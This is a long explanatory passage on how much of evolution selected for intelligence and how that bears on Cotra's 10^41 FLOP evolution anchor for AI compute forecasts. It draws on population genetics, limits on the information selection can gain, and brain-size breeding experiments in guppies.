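# How Much of Evolution Was Selection for Intelligence, and What That Does to Evolution-Based Estimates of AI Compute

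## The claim, and the compute estimate it would lower

The evolution anchor is an estimate of how much computation all the nervous systems in the history of animal life have performed, about 10^41 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Forecasters of artificial intelligence use it as a rough upper limit on the computation needed to build a human-level mind. Evolution produced human intelligence, so a developer who repeated all of that computation ought to get something comparable, and a better method than evolution's ought to need less. Cotra (2020) derived the figure in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. TAI is transformative AI, software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

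The ceiling of 10^41 may be much too high, because natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and intelligence only sometimes does. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) write in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that "Only a small portion of evolutionary optimization on Earth has been selection for intelligence." If they are right, an engineer who trained a system directly on thinking could skip most of that computation. How much depends on which animals gained by being cleverer, how often, and by how much.

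### Fitness and the traits that selection acts on

Fitness is the expected contribution of an organism, or of a gene variant, to later generations. Natural selection occurs when a heritable difference between individuals affects their fitness, so that variants with higher fitness become more common. Biologists express the strength of this effect as a selection coefficient, s. A variant with s = 0.01 leaves 1% more offspring on average than its rival.

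Intelligence is not part of that definition. A variant that gives squirrels a better memory for where they buried their nuts spreads if its carriers raise more young, just as a variant for thicker fur or parasite resistance would. If the same variant also delays the first litter, its carriers can leave fewer descendants than forgetful squirrels that breed earlier. Selection for cognition therefore means differences in fitness that arise from differences in learning, memory, problem-solving or other information processing. It can be strong, weak or absent in a given population, and selection acts against cognition where the drawbacks of a brain's extra capacity outweigh the benefits.

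Brains also change for reasons that have little to do with thinking. A trait changes by direct selection when it affects fitness, and by correlated response when it shares genes with another trait that affects fitness. If many of the same genes enlarge both body and brain, a run of cold winters that favours big bodies will also make the population's brains bigger, even if no animal benefits from the extra brain tissue.

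### What counts as intelligence

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Legg and Hutter (2007) opened a paper on the subject with R. L. Gregory's complaint that innumerable tests of intelligence exist and nobody is quite certain what they measure. Legg's doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence (2008) defined it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as quoted in Manning's *Safe Superintelligence*. For animals, this report uses the word to mean learning, memory, problem-solving and other information processing, as in the definition of selection for cognition.

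The answer depends on how broadly we define selection for intelligence. A worm that steers towards the smell of bacteria is processing information, so on the broadest definition much of the evolution of nervous systems counts as selection for cognition. AI forecasters are mostly interested in something narrower. Under Cotra's evolution hypothesis, a transformative model needs some critical ability that evolution optimised for, such as learning a new skill from few examples. Shulman and Bostrom focus on abstract reasoning and general problem-solving, which they contrast with fast instinctive reactions and a finely tuned visual system. On the narrow definition, the share of evolution that counts could be tiny.

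Nobody can test the intelligence of an extinct animal, so much of the evidence concerns brain size, which fossil skulls preserve. But large animals have large brains, and an elephant's weighs more than three times as much as a human's. Biologists therefore use relative brain size, or encephalization, which compares a brain with the one they would expect in an animal of that body size. This measure can also mislead, because a lineage (a line of descent, such as a species and its ancestors) in which bodies shrink faster than brains will score higher without having become any cleverer. Extra tissue may also serve smell, sight or the control of limbs. Animals with small brains can be good problem-solvers too. Shulman and Bostrom cite a crow named Betty, whose brain weighed less than ten grams. With no prior training, she bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out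 of a tube. Growth in relative brain size is decent evidence that selection favored more neural tissue, but weaker evidence that it favored problem-solving.

### From nematodes to 10^41

Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the amount of computation going on at a typical moment. For the time, she reasoned that virtually all animals have neurons, so nervous systems must be about as old as the animal kingdom, and she took a date of roughly 600 million years ago from an online database of evolutionary divergences. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16. (A later line of the same passage speaks of about a billion years, or 3 × 10^16 seconds. The difference is small beside the other uncertainties.)

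For the computation she turned to nematodes, a phylum of small worms. Estimates put between 10^20 and 10^22 of them alive at once, and she used 10^21. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals, and she allowed each worm 10^4 FLOP per second (FLOP/s), a little over one operation per synapse per second. All the world's nematodes together then perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10^24, nearly as much, but humans have been that numerous for a sliver of the period while tiny animals have probably been abundant throughout. So Cotra took the nematode as her "average ancestor", and the product is:

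10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

Each factor is a guess to the nearest power of ten, and Cotra says she did not investigate them very thoroughly. Some later accounts give a different total. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10^45, ten thousand times the number in Cotra's report.

The evolution anchor has the highest compute estimate of the six hypotheses that Cotra combined. The lowest starts from the computation in one human brain between birth and adulthood and has a median of about 10^27 FLOP. Three extrapolations from existing neural networks have medians between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. Cotra gave the evolution anchor 10% of the weight and set aside another 10% for the possibility that even this much computation would not be enough, in which case she assumed that nobody builds transformative AI this century.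 She thought that 25% for that possibility would also be defensible, but could not see a case for 50%. Because of this possibility, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) calls the anchor a "soft" upper bound.

She already suspected that evolution was wasteful. The size of an animal population depends on how many the habitat can feed, and nobody tuned it to find intelligence efficiently. The fitness signal was also often very noisy, whereas a designed environment could test precisely the behaviour its designer wanted. She still centred her estimate on 10^41, partly for simplicity, since she had spent the least time on this hypothesis. She also thought she might have undercounted elsewhere, for instance by ignoring the precursors of neurons, and treated the missing discount as a "fudge" to make up for that. Finally, she thought it would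 be odd for the estimate to fall below her highest neural-network estimate, 10^38, when the evolution hypothesis is meant to reflect the view that human methods work badly. That last reason is about keeping her hypotheses consistent with one another and is not evidence about how selection worked. Her distribution does allow for some waste through a long tail towards smaller amounts, but she did not derive the tail from any measurement of selection.

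In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, calls the evolution analysis "very conservative" because machine learning can progress much faster than the trial and error of natural selection. According to Astral Codex Ten, dropping every anchor except the most plausible one, a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours to days, would barely change the overall forecast. The evolution anchor matters most to people who doubt that present methods will lead to transformative AI and who want to know how much compute would be needed in a bad case.

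### Shulman and Bostrom's argument

Shulman and Bostrom examined a claim made by several philosophers and technologists that, since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers could do the same by running evolutionary algorithms on fast enough computers. Evolutionary algorithms are programs that generate variants, score them and breed from the best. The claim depends on an estimate of how much computing would match evolution, and their first step was to exclude work that engineers need not repeat. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that cells use to handle energy, though evolving those molecules may have taken a large part of all the selection that ever occurred.

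They then restricted the count to organisms with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. This cuts the number of organisms from some 5 × 10^30 bacteria and other prokaryotes alive today to about 10^19 insects. They counted neurons because scoring candidates usually takes most of the compute in an evolutionary algorithm, and scoring a candidate for intelligence plausibly means simulating its brain as it develops, learns and acts.

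They argued that even that total overstates the compute needed, because an organism's reproductive success does not depend on intelligence alone. Better information processing often uses more energy or slows maturation, and these drawbacks can outweigh the benefits of cleverer behaviour. In very deadly surroundings, an animal has little time to benefit from a greater capacity to learn. Where selection for intelligence is weak, each improvement takes longer to spread, which also delays any later improvement that depends on it. A great deal of selection also acts on traits unrelated to thinking. Their example is the evolutionary race between parasites and immune systems, in which each side must keep changing to hold its place.

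They credit Legg's thesis for two parts of the idea. Legg had argued that because nervous systems are relatively young, humans could retrace evolution's progress in much less time and with less computation, though he conceded that the unadjusted total was far out of reach. He had also noted that natural fitness does not select only for intelligence, and had discussed the promise of artificial environments that would score candidates on a smooth series of pure intelligence tests.

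Shulman and Bostrom thought it plausible that an engineer could use many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less computation than evolution did, but found no basis for saying whether the savings would be 5 orders, 10 or 25. People who quote these numbers as the discount for weak selection on intelligence read too much into them, because they also cover other inefficiencies. Besides the energy demands of brains, deadly habitats and parasites, the list behind them includes evolution's tendency to get stuck on designs that are good but not the best, and the repeated appearance of mutations that have always been lethal. Those last two would waste computation even if every animal had lived or died by an intelligence test. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 starts from neurons, so it already leaves out the cellular machinery, which can't be deducted a second time.

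The argument also assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck, an assumption they spend most of their paper examining. Every intelligent species will find that its own planet produced intelligence, however rarely planets do. If Earth was one success among a vast number of failures, a single rerun of its history would probably not produce intelligence, and the compute needed would be larger than any sum over Earth's animals.

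The blogger meanderingmoose drew the opposite conclusion from the same biological fact. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that neural computation affects evolution only through fitness, which puts it on a par with the workings of the heart, the gut or the weather. A count of the computation that evolution did would therefore have to include all of them, down to the molecules, and the post arrives at 10^70 FLOP. (Its stated inputs multiply to 10^60, the figure that Ahuja and Schmidt list for it.) The premise is right, and Shulman and Bostrom start from it too. Whether it raises or lowers the estimate depends on a distinction that Ahuja and Schmidt draw between what it in fact took evolution to produce human intelligence and what it would take people to do something similar with modern tools. The first total includes the computation in hearts. A developer who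 can train a system on a cognitive objective, such as prediction or problem-solving, instead of survival has no need to simulate hearts, and that developer's total is the relevant one for an upper bound on the compute needed to build AI.

### Checking the range

Shulman and Bostrom's range of 10^31 to 10^44 is a speed in FLOP/s, for a computer that would replay a billion years of evolution in one year. Cotra's 10^41 is a total number of FLOP, so the two can't be compared directly.

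Their low end also looks like a slip. They give 10^19 insects the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which makes 10^24, and add a factor of ten for all other animals. Simple models of a neuron need about 1,000 FLOP/s, and an electrically realistic one about 1.2 million. More detailed models add three or four orders of magnitude to that, which takes the top to about 10^10. At the other end, models that treat groups of neurons as units save two or three orders on the simple ones, which leaves 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron. Squeezing a billion years into one means running 10^9 times faster than life:

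Low end: 10^25 neurons × 1 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP/s

High end: 10^25 neurons × 10^10 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^44 FLOP/s

The high end agrees with the printed one. The low end is 10^34, a thousand times the printed 10^31. The printed figure would require each neuron to perform a thousandth of an operation per second. Perhaps they subtracted the three orders of magnitude twice. Their text fits the corrected value better. They say even a century of Moore's law, at 6.7 years per factor of ten, could not close the gap from the 10^16 FLOP/s of the fastest supercomputer of the day. A century at that rate gives about 15 factors of ten, which would almost exactly reach 10^31 but fall well short of 10^34.

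A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the totals are as follows.

| | Cotra | Shulman and Bostrom, low | Shulman and Bostrom, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10^16 seconds | 10^9 years (3 × 10^16 seconds) | 10^9 years (3 × 10^16 seconds) |
| Nervous systems | 10^21 nematodes | 10^25 neurons, a tenth of them in insects | 10^25 neurons, a tenth of them in insects |
| FLOP/s for each | 10^4 per animal | 1 per neuron | 10^10 per neuron |
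| FLOP/s for all together | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^35 |
| Total FLOP | 10^41 | 3 × 10^41 | 3 × 10^51 |

Once the error is corrected, the bottom of the range is almost the same as Cotra's anchor, and the remaining factor of three comes from the longer period. The agreement is partly luck, since one count rests on worms and the other starts from insects and adds a round factor of ten for everything else. With the simple neuron model, at 1,000 FLOP/s, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons give 3 × 10^44 FLOP. So 10^41 is at the low end of what these inputs allow, and any discount for weak selection applies to a starting figure that could itself be several orders of magnitude too low.

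### Share and efficiency

The phrase "only a small portion" conflates two quantities that need different kinds of evidence to estimate. One is the share of the computation that took place in animals and periods where cognition was under selection at all, meaning that a somewhat better learner could expect to leave more descendants. The other is how efficient selection was in those animals and periods.

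On Cotra's assumptions, nearly all of the 10^41 FLOP ran in animals about as simple as a nematode. By Shulman and Bostrom's count, there were fewer than 10^7 humans before agriculture. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, they managed at most 10^22 FLOP/s in total, a thousandth of the worms' total. If better learning made no difference to a worm's prospects, the share of compute that went into selection for intelligence is very small. But it would be wrong to count only big-brained animals, because the ancestors of humans were themselves tiny for a long time, and neurons and synapses took shape in such animals. Selection also favored intelligence outside the human line. Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved complex learning, memory and tool use, and the last ancestor that humans share with octopuses was a wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Fossils, genomes and comparisons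 between living species can provide some evidence of how widespread such selection was.

Efficiency is about how well selection picked out better brains in populations where cognition did matter. In a species of fish, for example, a tenth of the variation in number of offspring might come from differences in learning, and the rest from parasites, body size and luck. The 10^41 includes the computation of every brain in the population, but the number of offspring each fish leaves is only weak evidence of how good its brain was. Breeding experiments, field measurements of survival and reproduction, and computer simulations of evolution can be used to estimate how weak that evidence is.

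As a first approximation, the share and the efficiency multiply. If, to use invented figures, 1% of the computation took place under selection for cognition, and that selection was a thousandth as efficient as training on a cognitive objective, the anchor would fall by five orders of magnitude, to 10^36 FLOP. Scaling the anchor in proportion is safer for the share than for the efficiency. Selection that is a hundred times weaker does not necessarily waste a hundred times as much computation, because a variant with even a slight advantage can spread through a large population if the advantage lasts.

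## What theory says about weak and intermittent selection

Population geneticists have two sets of equations for the pace of evolution. One describes traits such as brain size, which vary smoothly and depend on many genes. The other describes a single new gene variant, from the mutation that creates it until it spreads to the whole population or disappears. In the simplest versions of both, selection that is a hundred times weaker produces change a hundred times more slowly. There are exceptions in which the slowdown is much smaller or much larger.

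### The breeder's equation

Livestock breeders predict the effect of one round of selection with a short formula:

R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is the difference between a trait's average among the animals that breed and its average across their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of variation among individuals that comes from additive genetic differences, the kind that offspring reliably inherit. R is the change in the average from one generation to the next. Suppose a strain of mice has brains averaging 450 mg, and a breeder picks parents averaging 460 mg. With a heritability of 0.4, the next generation will average 454 mg.

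In the wild nobody picks the parents, and fitness usually rises or falls gradually with a trait. Lande and Arnold (1983) adapted the formula to this case, and Rogers (2023), in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, gives a short derivation. The selection differential turns out to equal the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is an individual's fitness divided by the population average. Heritability is the additive genetic variance, V_A, divided by the total variance, V_P. Putting both into the breeder's equation gives

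R = V_A × Cov(w, z) / V_P = V_A × β

Here w is relative fitness, z is the trait, and β, the selection gradient, is the slope of a line through a plot of w against z. Field biologists measure selection on cognition by estimating β from measurements of the trait and counts of surviving offspring. The response is proportional to β, so if clever animals have a hundredth of the advantage, the population improves a hundredth as fast, provided that its genetic variance stays the same.

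Lande (1979) had already extended the formula to several traits at once, in a study of brain and body size. For those two traits it becomes

change in brain size = V_brain × β_brain + C × β_body

change in body size = C × β_brain + V_body × β_body

C is the genetic covariance, which is positive when the same genes tend to enlarge both traits. Each β now measures the effect of one trait on fitness while the other stays constant. For example, among the shield bugs that Lande and Arnold studied after a spell of high mortality, a larger thorax helped a bug of a given wing size to survive. Strong selection for smaller wings hid this effect, because bugs with large thoraxes also tend to have large wings.

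### Brains that grow because bodies do

Suppose that body size and brain size, both measured in standard deviations, each have a genetic variance of 0.5, and that their genetic covariance C is 0.2. If selection favours larger bodies with a gradient of 0.1 and brain size has no effect on fitness, brains still grow by 0.02 standard deviations a generation, or one standard deviation every 50 generations. If larger brains slightly reduced fitness, with a gradient of −0.02, brains would still grow at half that rate.

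*The effect of selection on brain and body size association in rats* (Atchley 1984) measured this effect in rats from a long breeding programme. The breeders had selected only on weight gain between three and nine weeks of age. After 23 generations, the lines bred for fast growth had brains about 2.5 standard deviations larger than those of the control lines. Atchley's averages for males work out to bodies about 30% heavier and brains about 15% larger, so brains grew but became smaller relative to body size. The lines bred for slow growth had no clear reduction in brain size, and the two control lines drifted apart by chance.

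Selection on brain or body size may affect the other trait less in some groups. *Bigger Brains Led to Bigger Bodies?* (Grabowski 2016) reports Lande's proposal that the genetic correlation between brain and body size is lower in primates than in other mammals, at around 0.2. Grabowski points out that even with this correlation, selection on either trait would change the other, so selection for larger brains can also enlarge bodies. For a population to evolve larger brains while body size stays the same, selection has to favour larger brains and smaller bodies at once.

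Henriksen, Johnsson and colleagues (2016), in *The domesticated brain*, crossed domestic chickens with their wild progenitor. They found that separate genes were behind the differences in brain mass and body mass, and concluded that neither trait directly constrains the other. However, their cross identifies genes behind the differences between two populations after extreme selection for heavy birds. These need not be the genes that make brain and body mass vary together within a wild population.

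Smaller bodies explain only a small part of the decline in human brain size over the past 10,000 years. Hawks (2011), in *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution*, used measurements of living people to estimate that selection on body mass would change brain volume by about 4.3 ml per kilogram. Humans lost less than 5 kg over that period, which would account for at most about 22 ml, but skull capacity in several regions fell by 100 to 150 ml. Selection must have favored smaller brains, or a trait more closely tied to brain size than body mass is.

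Most of the brain-size studies reviewed in *Controlling for body size leads to inferential biases in the biological sciences* inferred ecological selection on relative brain size without considering whether selection on body size had caused a correlated change.

### The fate of a new mutation

The breeder's equation takes genetic variation as given, but over long periods mutation has to supply it. Even a useful mutation usually disappears, because it starts as a single copy and its first carrier may die young or happen to pass on the other copy of the gene. Such random changes in the frequency of gene variants are called genetic drift, which is stronger in small populations. Biologists express its strength as an effective population size, Ne, the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one.

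Fisher, Haldane and Wright worked out the chance that a mutation survives for particular cases in the 1920s and 1930s, and Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, built on their results. Fixation means that a variant has replaced all its rivals. Take a population of N animals with two copies of each gene, let Ne equal N, and let each copy of the new variant add s to its carrier's fitness. The chance of fixation is then

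(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

When s is small but 4Ns is large, this chance is nearly 2s, so a mutation with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of taking over. If s is zero, the chance is 1/(2N), because one of the 2N copies must eventually replace the rest and each is equally likely to do so. The table applies the formula to a population of 10,000.

| Size of the effect, s | Chance that a helpful mutation fixes | Chance that an equally harmful one fixes |
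|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 50 | practically none |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500 | practically none |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 268,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1 in 16,500 | 1 in 24,600 |
| 0 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

To get the pace of adaptation, multiply this chance by the supply of mutations. If each gene copy has a probability μ of mutating to a better variant in any generation, the population produces 2Nμ such mutations per generation. Each one fixes with probability 2s, so useful variants replace old ones at a rate of

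2Nμ × 2s = 4Nμs per generation

With N at 10,000, μ at one in a million and s at 0.01, one replacement occurs every 2,500 generations. With s at 0.0001, one occurs every 250,000. (If Ne differs from N, the formula uses Ne instead.) Once under way, a replacement also takes longer when s is smaller. The ratio of new copies to old grows by a factor of about 1 + s per generation, so a variant needs about 9.2/s generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%. This takes 920 generations when s is 0.01 and 92,000 when s is 0.0001.

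The proportionality breaks down as s approaches 1/(2Ne), which is 0.00005 in this population. In the last rows of the table, the fixation rate hardly drops as selection weakens, but selection barely separates helpful mutations from harmful ones. At an s of 0.00001, a helpful mutation fixes only one and a half times as often as a harmful one. The lecture notes *Adaptive fixations* (2024) point out that population size and s appear in Kimura's formula only as a product, so selection can act on smaller advantages in a larger population. If Ne is a million, the threshold is 0.0000005. Drift is therefore a smaller problem for the abundant nematodes in Cotra's estimate than for great apes.

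The rate 4Nμs also assumes that the population spends most of its time waiting for the next useful mutation. *Is adaptation limited by mutation?* questions this, because existing populations may already have enough genetic diversity to adapt to most changes. In that case, the supply of new mutations, and therefore population size, would matter less.

Very large populations have the opposite problem, with many useful mutations circulating at once. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* (Weissman and Barton, 2012) found that these mutations compete and slow adaptation. Replacements can't exceed about one per centimorgan every 200 generations, where a centimorgan is a stretch of chromosome that recombination cuts about once in a hundred transmissions. That would be five replacements a generation for a genome 1,000 centimorgans long. If a population near this limit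 lost some of its selection for cognition, its adaptation could slow by much less than the simple formula implies.

### A benefit that comes and goes

Being clever may help in a drought and be a waste of energy in ordinary years. Suppose that a variant which improves memory has an advantage of 0.01 in one generation out of ten, and that in the other nine its larger brain costs 0.001. Its average advantage is

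0.1 × 0.01 − 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0001

The variant's average advantage is 0.0001, a hundredth of its advantage in the hard generations. (Fitness compounds, so the exact method is to average logarithms, but the result is nearly the same.) In a population of 10,000, this average is only twice the drift threshold. Someone who studied the animals during a drought would measure an s of 0.01 and overestimate the long-run pace of evolution a hundredfold.

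The average advantage is a hundredth of the peak because the disadvantage of better memory in ordinary generations nearly cancels its benefit in droughts, so small changes to the numbers can change the average a lot. With no disadvantage in ordinary generations, the average is 0.001, a tenth of the peak. With the disadvantage included, the average is 0.0012 if droughts hit 20% of generations. If they hit 9%, it falls just below zero, and selection slowly removes the better memory. The break-even frequency is about 9.1%.

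Averaging works well when hard generations are scattered, but they may also come in long runs. Suppose the variant makes up half the gene copies in a population of 10,000 when 9,000 easy generations begin. A disadvantage of 0.001 per generation reduces it to about 1 copy in 8,000, or two or three copies in the whole population. There is a good chance that drift will eliminate those copies before the next 1,000 hard generations favor the variant again. If it does, the population has to wait for the mutation to happen again, even though the average advantage is still 0.0001.

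An ability that is rarely needed can fail to evolve even if it would be extremely valuable when needed. Reed warblers can tell a cuckoo's egg from their own despite very subtle differences, yet they feed cuckoo chicks that look nothing like theirs. Dornhaus argues in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”* that this is probably because the birds reject so many cuckoo eggs that they seldom meet a chick, so recognising one hardly affects fitness.

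### When learning pays

Johnston (1982) is an early source on the disadvantages of learning. Dornhaus separates those that exist whether or not an animal uses the ability, such as building and maintaining neural tissue, from those that arise only when it does, such as the energy used in firing neurons. The largest disadvantages may be less obvious. A learner spends time gathering information that it could spend gathering food, and it makes mistakes until it has learned.

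Some solitary bees in the southwestern United States feed on a single species of cactus. They are born knowing what its flowers look like and how to handle them, so they waste little time and make few errors. Bumblebees can learn to feed from almost any flower, and from tunnels and mazes that scientists build, but a beginner may take a while to learn what a flower is. The cactus bee does better where its cactus always grows, but loses that advantage to the bumblebee where the flowers vary.

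Stephens (1991) analysed this trade-off in terms of predictability within a lifetime and between generations. In an invented example, an animal makes 100 choices in its life between two foods, one of which is better. An animal with an inborn preference gets every choice right if the better food is the one its ancestors ate, which happens with probability p, so it averages 100p good choices. A learner guesses the first ten times and gets five right, then sticks to the better food for the other 90, which makes 95. Learning is better only if p is below 0.95, and the upkeep of a larger brain lowers that threshold. If instead the better food changes at random from one choice to the next, both animals average 50, and the learner gets no benefit from the larger brain it has to maintain.

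Learning should evolve where conditions change between generations but stay fairly steady within a life. Dornhaus cites Dunlap and Stephens (2009) for the point that learning doesn't help when the best strategy changes too quickly or the cues are too unreliable. Sticklebacks seem to fit this pattern. Those that live near lake bottoms are good at learning landmarks, while those in open water, where there are few reliable cues, never evolved the skill.

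Conditions also change for a lineage over time. Dornhaus notes that closely related species can repeatedly gain and lose a skill, which would make selection for learning intermittent over long periods as well as from year to year. This matters mostly for the narrow definition of intelligence, because a cactus bee's inborn skills count only under the broad one.

### The budget for selection

Even in a species where greater intelligence is always an advantage, selection for cognition competes with selection for other traits. Selection works through deaths and failures to breed, and a population can sustain only a limited number of these in each generation. Haldane (1957) called the total number of deaths needed to fix a variant the cost of natural selection, and found that it does not depend on how strongly selection favours the variant.

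In a species with one copy of each gene, if a variant with advantage s has reached frequency p, about s(1 − p) of the population dies each generation for lack of it, and the variant's frequency rises by about s × p(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives 1/p deaths per unit increase in frequency, as a multiple of the population size, so the number of deaths does not depend on s. From a starting frequency p₀ to fixation, the deaths add up to ln(1/p₀) times the population size. A variant that starts at 1 in 10,000 therefore requires deaths equal to about nine times the population. If the species can spare a tenth of its members each generation, that takes 92 generations, with no deaths left over for selecting anything else.

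Kimura showed that Haldane's cost is the same quantity as the information gained when a variant fixes, as *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts. For the variant that started at 1 in 10,000, that is log₂(10,000), or about 13 bits. Kimura concluded in his 1961 paper that a population that doubles and then loses half its members each generation can gain at most one bit per generation.

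Worden (1995) extended the limit to sexually reproducing species, and Worden (2022), *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates the result. Worden counts information in the phenotype, meaning observable body and behaviour. For example, a species gains one bit when it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed. If each pair has n offspring and only two survive, selection can add at most log₂(n/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen. All traits share this total, so Worden expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. Over 2 million years of human evolution, at 20 years per generation, it would have gained less than 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. He concludes that the new design information in the human brain must be tiny compared with what mammalian brains already had.

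MacKay (1999) reached a very different answer with a simple model, which Worden describes and disputes. In the model, a genome has G positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In each generation the population doubles and the less fit half dies. If variation comes only from mutation, the population gains up to about one bit per generation, in agreement with Kimura. With sex, each child receives a new mixture of its parents' genes, which keeps restoring the spread in fitness that selection acts on. The spread and the gain per generation are both of the order of √G. Worden puts the human genome at about 10^8 bits, which would allow up to 10^4 bits per generation.

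Worden mainly objects to adding up fitness position by position. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme in it fails, and a brain needs its cells to connect in the right way, so fitness is closer to a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. This is a good argument about building a new organ from scratch. It is weaker for small adjustments to a brain that already works, because MacKay assumed only that many small changes add up approximately, and many traits do depend on large numbers of genes with small effects. But MacKay's rate can't last, because in his model a genome that starts with half its positions good has nothing left to gain after some tens of thousands of generations.

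Worden also complained that MacKay never defined information in a way that related to the phenotype. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, dealt with that problem and proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probable outcomes of evolution from what drift and mutation would produce alone. They do this for the population, for the genotype and for the phenotype, and show that the phenotype can never hold more information than the genotype, nor the genotype more than the population. A limit on the last therefore applies to all three. In any generation the gain is at most

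k × N × C

where N is the population size, k is 1 for asexual species and 2 when selection acts on both parents, and C is a measure of how much relative fitness varies.

Kimura and Worden left out chance, so their limits lack the factor N. In a finite population, drift will fix one variant or another even without selection. Weak selection only has to change the odds of which variant is fixed, and it can yield up to N bits per unit of C. Strong selection also fixes the favored variant faster than drift would, and most of the variation in fitness is used up in doing so. In the extreme case, where only carriers of a new variant can breed and it takes over in a single generation, the yield drops to one bit per unit. The older limits are correct for that case but too strict for a trait that depends on many genes under weak selection.

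Weak selection on many genes can work even below the drift threshold. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 gene positions, each with an s of 0.01, which is too small for selection to control any one position in a population of that size. The genome still held 88 bits of information. By the definition of a bit, that corresponds to having the better variant at about two-thirds of the positions, where drift alone would leave half. So the threshold of 1/(2Ne) applies to a single mutation, and a trait affected by thousands of genes can keep responding to selection that is too weak to fix any of them reliably. As MacKay had claimed, recombination helped, since simulated populations without it held less information for the same variation in fitness.

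For a population with an Ne of 10,000 and a C of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation, enough in theory to fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. At Worden's one bit per generation, the same period would yield a million bits, 600 times less. (The paper equates a C of 0.03 with a fitness variance of 0.018, but its own formula gives 0.042.) Hledík and colleagues doubt that a gain this large occurred. Some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and selection that changed direction would have undone earlier progress, as the ordinary generations do in the memory example.

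The two limits have different consequences for an estimate that counts every animal. Worden's limit depends on how many offspring a pair has, so a species of a trillion worms can gain no more information per generation than a species of a thousand, and nearly all the computation in the larger species is redundant. The limit of Hledík and colleagues rises by up to k × C bits with each additional animal. For weak selection, C is proportional to the variance in relative fitness, so if differences in cognition explain 1% of that variance, roughly 1% of the limit is available for improving cognition.

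## Breeding experiments that select for brains and learning

In the wild, differences in cognition may explain only a small part of the variation in fitness. In a laboratory, the experimenter can make them explain most of it by breeding only from the animals with larger brains or better memories. This is the closest biological equivalent to training a system on a cognitive objective. Mery recounts in his doctoral thesis, *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), that Tryon had bred rats for maze learning by 1940 and that other researchers later bred flies that were easier to train. In those experiments a learning score alone decided which animals bred, so losses in other traits had little effect on selection. Two newer programmes, one with fish and one with fruit flies, also measured those losses.

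### Guppies bred for brain size

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing it, so the researchers first let each pair produce at least two clutches. According to *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, they scored each fish by how far its brain weight was above or below the weight expected for its body length, then added the two mates' scores. Offspring of the top quarter of pairs founded a large-brained line, and offspring of the bottom quarter founded a small-brained one. In later generations, they bred from the 30 highest- or lowest-scoring pairs. They ran the experiment three times in parallel, starting from 75 pairs each time, to produce six lines.

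If the scores follow a bell curve and mates pair at random, fish in the top quarter of pairs average about 0.9 standard deviations above the population, which is very strong selection. After only two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9% in relative brain size, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports a difference of 13.6% by the fourth generation and an unpublished figure of about 12.5% for the fifth. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, another paper on the same lines, reports a difference of 15.4% in the fifth generation, along with an 11.9% difference in the number of neurons. The lines moved in opposite directions, so if both moved equally, the large-brained fish gained about half of each brain-size difference over their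 ancestors.

New mutations are too rare to explain a 9% gap after two generations, especially one that appeared in all three pairs of lines. The wild-caught founders must already have carried the genetic variation.

The larger brains helped on some tests. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones on a numerical learning task. Healy and Rowe disputed that this showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended the learning interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found in *A larger brain confers a benefit* that large-brained males learned the route through a maze to a female faster than small-brained males.

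Selection on brain size also changed the fish in other ways, which is one reason for caution. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, linked larger brains to a more "proactive" personality. A bold fish that explores sooner might do well in a maze without learning any faster. Larger brains also showed no benefit in some tests. When 96 seventh-generation females took a serial reversal test, in which the rewarded choice keeps switching, brain size did not predict which learning strategies they used.

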